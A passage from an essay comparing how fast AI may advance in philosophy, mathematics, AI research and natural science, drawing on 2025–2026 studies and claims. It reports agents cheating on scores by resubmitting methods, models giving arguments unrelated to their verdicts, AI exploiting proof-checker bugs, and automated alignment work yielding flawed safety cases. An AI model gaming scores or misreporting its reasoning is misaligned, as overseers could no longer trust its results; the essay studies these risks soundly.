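| Recognising made-up statements | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The two groups got opposite results on the last two tests with the same model, possibly because Huan and colleagues' training worked better in mathematics itself. Cheng and colleagues' version of Qwen reached only 33 per cent on the same contest. With Gemma, every score in the table went down. On the planning test, one group scored the same untrained model at 10.7 and the other at 54.3, so most of the first group's 55-point gain probably reflects how it ran the test. A model can score higher by learning to finish its answer and put it in the expected form, without getting better at planning.

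Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at law, finance and medicine, which are closer to philosophy because they require interpretation and weighing conflicting evidence. They compared 18 public models with the versions they were developed from. Those trained on mathematics or programming gained an average of 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. They then trained a small model three times, each time on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics or programming again made the model worse at the knowledge questions.

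This is evidence against broad transfer, but it isn't very strong. The version that practised on the knowledge questions also became worse at them, though it improved at mathematics. If practising on those questions doesn't help, it isn't surprising that practising on algebra doesn't either. Some of the scores are also implausibly low. A finance model and its predecessor got 1.28 and 3.26 per cent on a medical test whose possible answers are yes, no and maybe, where guessing would do far better. They probably didn't give their answers in the required form.

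All these tests have answer keys, even the ones about law and common sense. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question about philosophy by also testing open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems with an answer key. Another was trained on ordinary conversation, with rewards from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

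After training, the two copies scored 79.8 and 79.2 per cent on standard mathematics problems, up from 71.6. They differed much more on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation in which a judge model compares answers with a rival's and the score is adjusted for length. The original model won 4.3 per cent of the time, the copy trained on mathematics 29.9 per cent and the copy trained on conversation 61.2 per cent. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from many subjects, won only 30.3 per cent. The pattern was the same in a model twice the size and with a different judge.

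Training on mathematics brought half of the possible improvement without a single open-ended prompt. People who expect philosophy to lag can point to the missing half, and their opponents can point to the half that was gained. I find the missing half more informative, because an untrained model is so bad at conversation that almost any practice in giving complete answers should help it. A thousand conversation prompts were enough to bring it to 34.8 per cent. But the missing half is imperfect evidence, because the reward model and the judge both estimate which answers people like. The copy trained on conversation had therefore practised for something very close to the test, and its answers could be more appealing without being better reasoned.

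The experiment also raises a problem for the verifier's law, since the copy trained on conversation almost caught up in mathematics without ever seeing an answer key. That may hold only for fairly easy problems. On recent AIME contests, the copy trained with a key scored 14.3 per cent and the other 11.7 per cent. A verifier probably matters more as problems become harder and a judge becomes less able to recognise a correct solution.

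No philosophers graded arguments in these experiments, and the models that Huan, Hu, Cheng, Yin and their colleagues trained are far smaller than the leading ones. With those limits, the results suggest that mathematics and programming will improve fastest and that philosophy will get some of the benefit, though how much is hard to predict. For philosophy to keep pace, either skills would have to transfer to it better than these groups found, or researchers would need a good way to reward philosophical work directly.

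Training on answer keys may also fail to improve a model's philosophical reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined whether models' written reasoning affected their answers, and whether it was complete enough for a reader to check. Rewarding correct final answers did not reliably improve either, even when the model became more accurate, though both improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This is a bigger problem in philosophy, where the explanation is most of the work, than in a mathematics contest that can be won with the right number and a poor explanation. A model could learn to give the accepted verdict on whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five patients, and attach an argument that had no part in how it reached that verdict.

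## Mathematics: contests, hard benchmarks and open problems

A contest that asks only for a number can reward a lucky guess, but mathematicians can also check a whole argument by computer. They write it in a formal language and check it with a program called a proof assistant. This makes mathematics the clearest test of the argument from checkable answers. If that argument is right, machines should be best at the parts of mathematics that a proof assistant can check and noticeably worse at the rest.

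### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how he uses Lean to check his own papers, and gives instructions for any colleague who subscribes to a leading AI model.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd. They first define "odd": a number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove that n² is odd, they have to supply another whole number that does for n² what k does for n. Since

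n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

the number 2k² + 2k works. If they supplied 2k² + k by mistake, the two sides would not match and Lean would reject the proof, whether a professor or a chatbot had written it.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how Lean does this in two stages. A large part of the program translates the proof, with all its shortcuts, into a very simple logical language, and then a small part, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. Mathematicians only have to trust the kernel, and they can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

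Human referees are much slower than proof-checking programs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then worked until 2014 to get a computer to check it. In November 2026, according to Xataka, one program checked a 17-million-line proof in 28 minutes.

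But Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone types this into Lean using its ordinary counting numbers, which include zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. But a different mistake could make a famous problem trivially easy, and Lean would accept the proof.

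Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any proof "checked in Lean". Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Bugs became a bigger worry in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

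### Contests and benchmarks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school pupils six problems over two days. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model worked under the pupils' time limits, without tools, and that former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same result soon afterwards.

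The OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, so this is not clearly a victory for checkable answers. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that AI could solve such problems in real time, because training on long proofs would take too many human graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* recounts his remark and notes that OpenAI seems to have found a more general method, which it has kept secret. Perhaps skill at problems with numerical answers carried over to writing proofs, or OpenAI found a good way to judge prose automatically. Either would encourage people who expect philosophy to keep up, although mathematical prose is much easier to judge than ethics.

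The medals were unofficial, and the IMO's president said he could not validate the companies' methods. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, written by a mathematics professor, objects that models often produce several solutions and submit the best, like a group of pupils who work separately and hand in one paper. In a parallel test, none of five publicly available models produced a completely correct solution. Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the researchers there. These doubts were reasonable in 2025 but are a poor guide to what came next.

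FrontierMath, a set of problems from Epoch AI, is much harder than the Olympiad. The best system scored about 5 per cent on its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the two tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could not account for most of the gain.

Every problem in Tier 4 has an answer that somebody already knows. Epoch AI also has a set of 68 open problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved only two of them within the fixed budget. A proof of an Erdős problem is harder to find than a proof of a known theorem, but in principle it is no harder to check.

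### Open problems since September 2026

Newer AI systems with much more computing power have gone well beyond two Erdős problems. The best-known cases are Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

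On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours, and that the Lean verification took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. The proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

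Mathematicians generally believe the result because the Lean code compiles. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the argument in the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the 166-page paper, which mathematicians have spent weeks on.

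On 6 October, OpenAI made its largest release, 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. A group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the results but did not endorse them.

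The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which says that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. None of the withdrawn papers had one. But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail, but as of mid-November nobody had done them systematically.

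It is also hard to judge how capable the model is. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which doesn't affect whether they are correct.

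The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November after working with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes strays from the usual estimate. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

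A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have misstated it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

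The table gives the state of the main claims at the end of November 2026.

| Claim | Announced | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean code compiles, but it differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean versions of about 42 per cent of main results; three papers withdrawn |
| Kakeya conjecture true in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Experts are studying the model's output |
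| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists accept the Lean code; the 1,147-page prose proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent programs accept the Lean proof; no person has read all of it |
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI) | 20 November | Incomplete: a file of numerical data is missing |

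Machines have therefore surpassed the leading mathematicians at proving stated theorems in at least some cases. Tanswell and Berg might still deny that a proof like Alpöge's gives properly mathematical justification, but mathematicians seem willing to believe the theorem. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent.

### Questions, definitions and theories

The evidence that machines can choose questions, invent definitions or build theories that connect one part of mathematics with another is much thinner.

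People chose almost all the famous questions above. The Clay Institute published its list in 2000, and OpenAI set its agents to work on it after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems. Alpöge also chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of his own proof.

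This is weak evidence that machines can't choose good questions, because hardly anyone has asked them to. A company that wants attention will pick a problem that is already famous. A little evidence that machines can choose good questions comes from Axiom Math, a start-up whose agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, into Lean. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, a member of its staff describes the agents finding tasks for themselves. But they were dividing up a job that people had set them, which is very different from deciding what mathematicians should study next.

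The most useful evidence about definitions comes from people who have tried to work with AI-written mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a known result about packing spheres in higher dimensions. The human team already working on the result tried to clean up the code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away and started again, with plenty of help from AI. The team wanted definitions and theorems that other people could use, and the AI's proof, though correct, didn't provide them.

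Buzzard had a similar reaction when Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with 13 million lines of code. He has a five-year grant to do the same thing and does not intend to stop. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, and he told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. His own version uses a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues explain that people formalise by hand partly to discover better definitions.

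Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, is more optimistic. She told Mehta that an in-house expert first taught the agents a human sense of taste and that they later picked it up on their own. She is selling the product, and the Stacks Project's human contributors had already chosen its definitions. Still, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the result as a library that others can build on, which the sphere-packing team had found missing. Whether mathematicians use it will be better evidence than either side's opinion.

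The disagreement about theories is partly about whether a proof should teach people anything. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians must communicate their ways of thinking as well as their proofs. The Navier–Stokes paper failed by that standard. Maynard told NPR that it was very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, but he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

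Avigad and colleagues single out OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function, because both contributed to mathematical understanding and other mathematicians built on them. These results are among the best counterexamples to the view that AI only produces unreadable proofs, though contributing an idea that others can use is still much less than building a theory.

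OpenAI's proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. On this view, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work within an existing programme. The rest of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, has no such programme, so Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though he admits that this could turn out to sound foolish. If a model solved it soon, that would be strong evidence that machines can build theories as well as complete them.

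### Are these as hard to check as philosophy?

Choosing questions and building theories in mathematics resemble philosophy in one respect, since no program can certify that a question is interesting or a definition is good. But mathematicians have indirect checks that philosophers mostly lack.

Mathematicians can test a definition by what people manage to prove with it. Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the code's proof of the theorem is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. A wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail somewhere.

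A developer could try to turn this into training by giving one group of AI provers a new definition, withholding it from another, and seeing which group proves more theorems or finds shorter proofs. But a model could learn to invent definitions that make thousands of boring theorems easy to prove. Somebody would still have to decide which theorems matter. Mathematicians don't always agree on that, and they might need years to find out whether a theory was worth having. Theory-building therefore looks more like laboratory biology than ethics on Wei's conditions for verifiability, because the feedback is slow and noisy but usually arrives.

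The same test would be much less informative in philosophy. Suppose a model proposed a definition of harm that let philosophers settle the case of the surgeon and the healthy visitor in two lines. The shorter argument would be no evidence that the definition was correct, since a definition that left out half of what people mean by harm might make it shorter still. Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate an existing idea into Lean, but they can usually compare the code with a precise textbook definition.

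Mathematicians can even test whether they have understood something. If they think they have grasped the new idea in Alpöge's proof, they can use it to prove another theorem and check the proof in Lean. Someone who thinks they understand why the surgeon must not kill the visitor can also apply the explanation to a new case, but then has to ask other people whether the verdict seems right.

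## AI research and other science done on computers

AI research is an experimental science whose experiments are programs. A computer can often test in an afternoon whether one way of training a language model is better than another, although nobody can prove it in Lean. The results are less certain than proofs, but they come much sooner than those of laboratory biology. If the order depends on checkable answers and money, machines should surpass people in AI research before most other sciences.

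### Why AI research may come early

An AI researcher tests a new idea by changing some code, training a small model and checking its score on a set of test questions. An AI agent, meaning a language model that works through many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser, can do all of this on a computer. Much of the work is also routine. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, notes that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person only a few hours. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly assumes that a great deal of AI research is software engineering.

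AI companies also use their own products. When Anthropic automates AI research, it improves the product it already sells. Erdil and Barnett doubted that automating research would be profitable because a developer captures so little of the benefit of other people's discoveries, but that objection is weaker here. Anthropic's engineers also find out quickly when Claude writes bad code, because they have to fix it. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before early 2025, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*.

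Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics that machines do well, where persistence turns up many results that people missed. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Unlike a proof, which stays valid however large the numbers in it are, a training method that works on a small model may fail on one a thousand times larger, and testing it at that size can be very expensive.

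Other scientists, such as climate modellers and economists who analyse existing data, also do much of their work on computers. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had little room left to improve on the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result doesn't require judging whether the study was good. AI research also has an advantage over these other sciences, because the language model that researchers experiment on is already on the computer. A climate model only represents the climate, so someone eventually has to compare it with real weather.

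### How long a task can be

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measure of how much of this work AI agents can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and record which ones a model completes. The model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. A model with a five-hour horizon may take much less than five hours to finish such a task.

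The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR fits an S-shaped curve on which the odds of success shrink by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. On this curve, the model would reach 90 per cent success only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

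Horizons at 50 per cent then grew quickly. Clark gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A few months later, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, because its collection has too few longer tasks. METR therefore can't tell whether a newer model has a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Adding longer tasks is expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

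### Measures from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

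Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, on this scale, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5. At that level, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the system would find the problem itself, decide what needed doing, test a solution and put it into use. "Leads" is therefore a slightly generous word, since a person still chooses and supervises the work. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

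OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. This is weak evidence that they can't plan, because a decision that takes one sentence to write may take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

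When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reports that without any help, agents succeeded on only 86 per cent of tasks, even when the tasks were under 15 minutes long. He estimates that the task length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time is roughly 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

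If a project needed ten short tasks in a row, each with an 86 per cent chance of success, and nobody corrected any mistakes, it would succeed only 22 per cent of the time. Agents notice some of their own mistakes, so this figure is too low. Naam also concedes that he is comparing different kinds of tasks. Researchers may step in because they have changed their minds or want to save time, so an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that METR's horizons overstate how long agents can be left alone with real research.

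### Is the research going faster?

A company could automate many tasks without speeding up its research much. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the research's speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

By November the estimate was higher. After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made scores grow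 about 1.7 times as fast, which is still a little less than double.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up progress in a whole field of research, but it has serious gaps. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says it did so to avoid helping others go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

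Employees reported a far bigger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company might be only twice as fast. Suppose AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the other 45 per cent unchanged. The whole would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. The unchanged part would take up around nine-tenths of that time, so making the rest of the work infinitely fast would raise the overall speed to only 2.2 times the original.

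OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of its researchers' effort. If those tasks turn out to be deciding what to study and what the evidence means, progress in AI research will depend on judgement that is hard to check.

### Doing the research and judging it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of judgement. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same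 questions, then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

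But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

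The agents had already received much of this criticism. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, and one reviewer pointed out that six hand-made statistics couldn't establish a general negative conclusion. The agents added caveats, but they needed to redesign the study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case their judgements could be used in training. But the reviewers might have rejected any paper, and there was no way to tell without a good one to test them on.

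Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these failures may not last.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got much better results. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The team chose ten ways in which models go wrong, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents worked in parallel to invent training methods for a small model. Each agent read the others' findings, wrote up a new method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated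 this cycle for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent, the share of the possible improvement achieved would be 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. The researchers combined the shares from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root, so a method that gained nothing on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

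The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their top method also beat the untrained model on a further test they had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas for reducing seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

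That comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each person proposed a method without seeing how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 and kept the best. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true level. So the comparison is weaker evidence than the success on unseen tests. It also covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that agents have surpassed alignment researchers at their whole job.

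Both studies used the same model, so the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents could discover within an hour that a method was bad, and they didn't need to know why. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when an experiment was good enough to justify a conclusion. The AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, but the agents gave serious and minor criticisms about the same weight. A low mark also didn't show them how to design a better study.

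People had already made the equivalent decisions for Chen and colleagues' agents. The study defines deception as stating something the model "privately knows to be false". To build a test for this, someone has to decide what it means for a program to know something and what would count as evidence that it does. These are philosophical questions, and the agents could improve their scores without considering them. The researchers also caught an agent cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

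### The philosophical part of alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could do alignment research as well as the best human experts without people having to trust them blindly. He divides this research into an empirical part and a conceptual part. Empirical research includes experiments on how models behave and what happens inside them. Conceptual research covers questions such as whether a future model would have reason to deceive its developers, and whether an argument that it is safe overlooks an important possibility. Neither experiments nor formal proofs can easily settle these questions, so they belong in the same category as philosophy.

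Carlsmith expects the conceptual part to be harder to automate because it is harder to evaluate. If an agent claims that a training method reduces deception, others can rerun the method and test the model in new situations. If it claims that no model trained in a certain way would ever seize power, they can't safely test this by giving one the chance. They have to judge the argument, and experts disagree about such arguments even when other experts wrote them. More agreement among AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake.

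*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes how an AI agent doing alignment research could, even without deliberate sabotage, produce a convincing safety case with a systematic error that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe. Kirgis and colleagues' graders could recognise the errors that agents made, partly because the graders had already spent months on the questions. There may be no such graders for a question that only an AI has studied.

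If Carlsmith is right, the order that Wei Dai expects between science and philosophy will also appear within AI research. Agents will become good at improving models' scores before they become good at deciding what the scores should measure. A comment on Carlsmith's essay on the forum LessWrong extends the argument to the whole field. Companies can eventually check capabilities research against something fairly objective, such as revenue, although revenue is a poor guide to whether a model is intelligent. They can also try again when the research fails. For alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty, and some failures would be permanent.

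The division between the empirical and conceptual parts isn't sharp, and Carlsmith thinks progress on the first could help with the second, according to a summary of his talk. For example, automated researchers could plant subtle errors in arguments about safety and measure how often human and AI reviewers find them. Part of the problem of judging arguments could then be studied by experiment, with measurable results. This would work best for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

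## Natural science and the pace of experiments

Chen and colleagues' agents could try a new training method every half hour because they were experimenting on a program. A biologist who wants to know whether a chemical protects cells from acid has to grow the cells, which divide at the same rate however capable the researcher is. Answers in natural science are fairly easy to check and the field attracts a lot of money, so if machines are slow to surpass people in it, the main reason will probably be the time and hands-on work that experiments require.

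### What AI does at each step

Most empirical research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, carrying it out, analysing the data and interpreting the result. In 2026, AI systems contribute to every step, but they still depend heavily on people to choose the question, do the physical work and decide what the result means.

AI systems can suggest many questions, but it is hard to tell which are worth asking. Krenn and Champion describe SciMuse, a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. The project now has over 4,000 rated ideas, but its creators still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. A model might learn to predict the ratings anyway, as reward models learn which answers people like, but it could then learn to produce ideas that only sound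 interesting.

Hypotheses are easier to automate than experiments. José Penadés of Imperial College London had spent ten years studying how certain antibiotic-resistant bacteria arise. His team's unpublished idea was that the bacteria form tails from different viruses, which lets them spread between hosts. Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı* reports that Google's "co-scientist" reached the same idea in two days and also suggested one the team had never considered. The comparison makes the system look more capable than it was, since it only had to propose an explanation for a puzzle biologists had already identified.

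AI has produced experimental designs that people apparently could not. Hundreds of researchers spent decades designing detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. An AI system that Krenn developed with two colleagues found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive. Laboratories have also carried out many of the quantum-physics experiments his programs designed.

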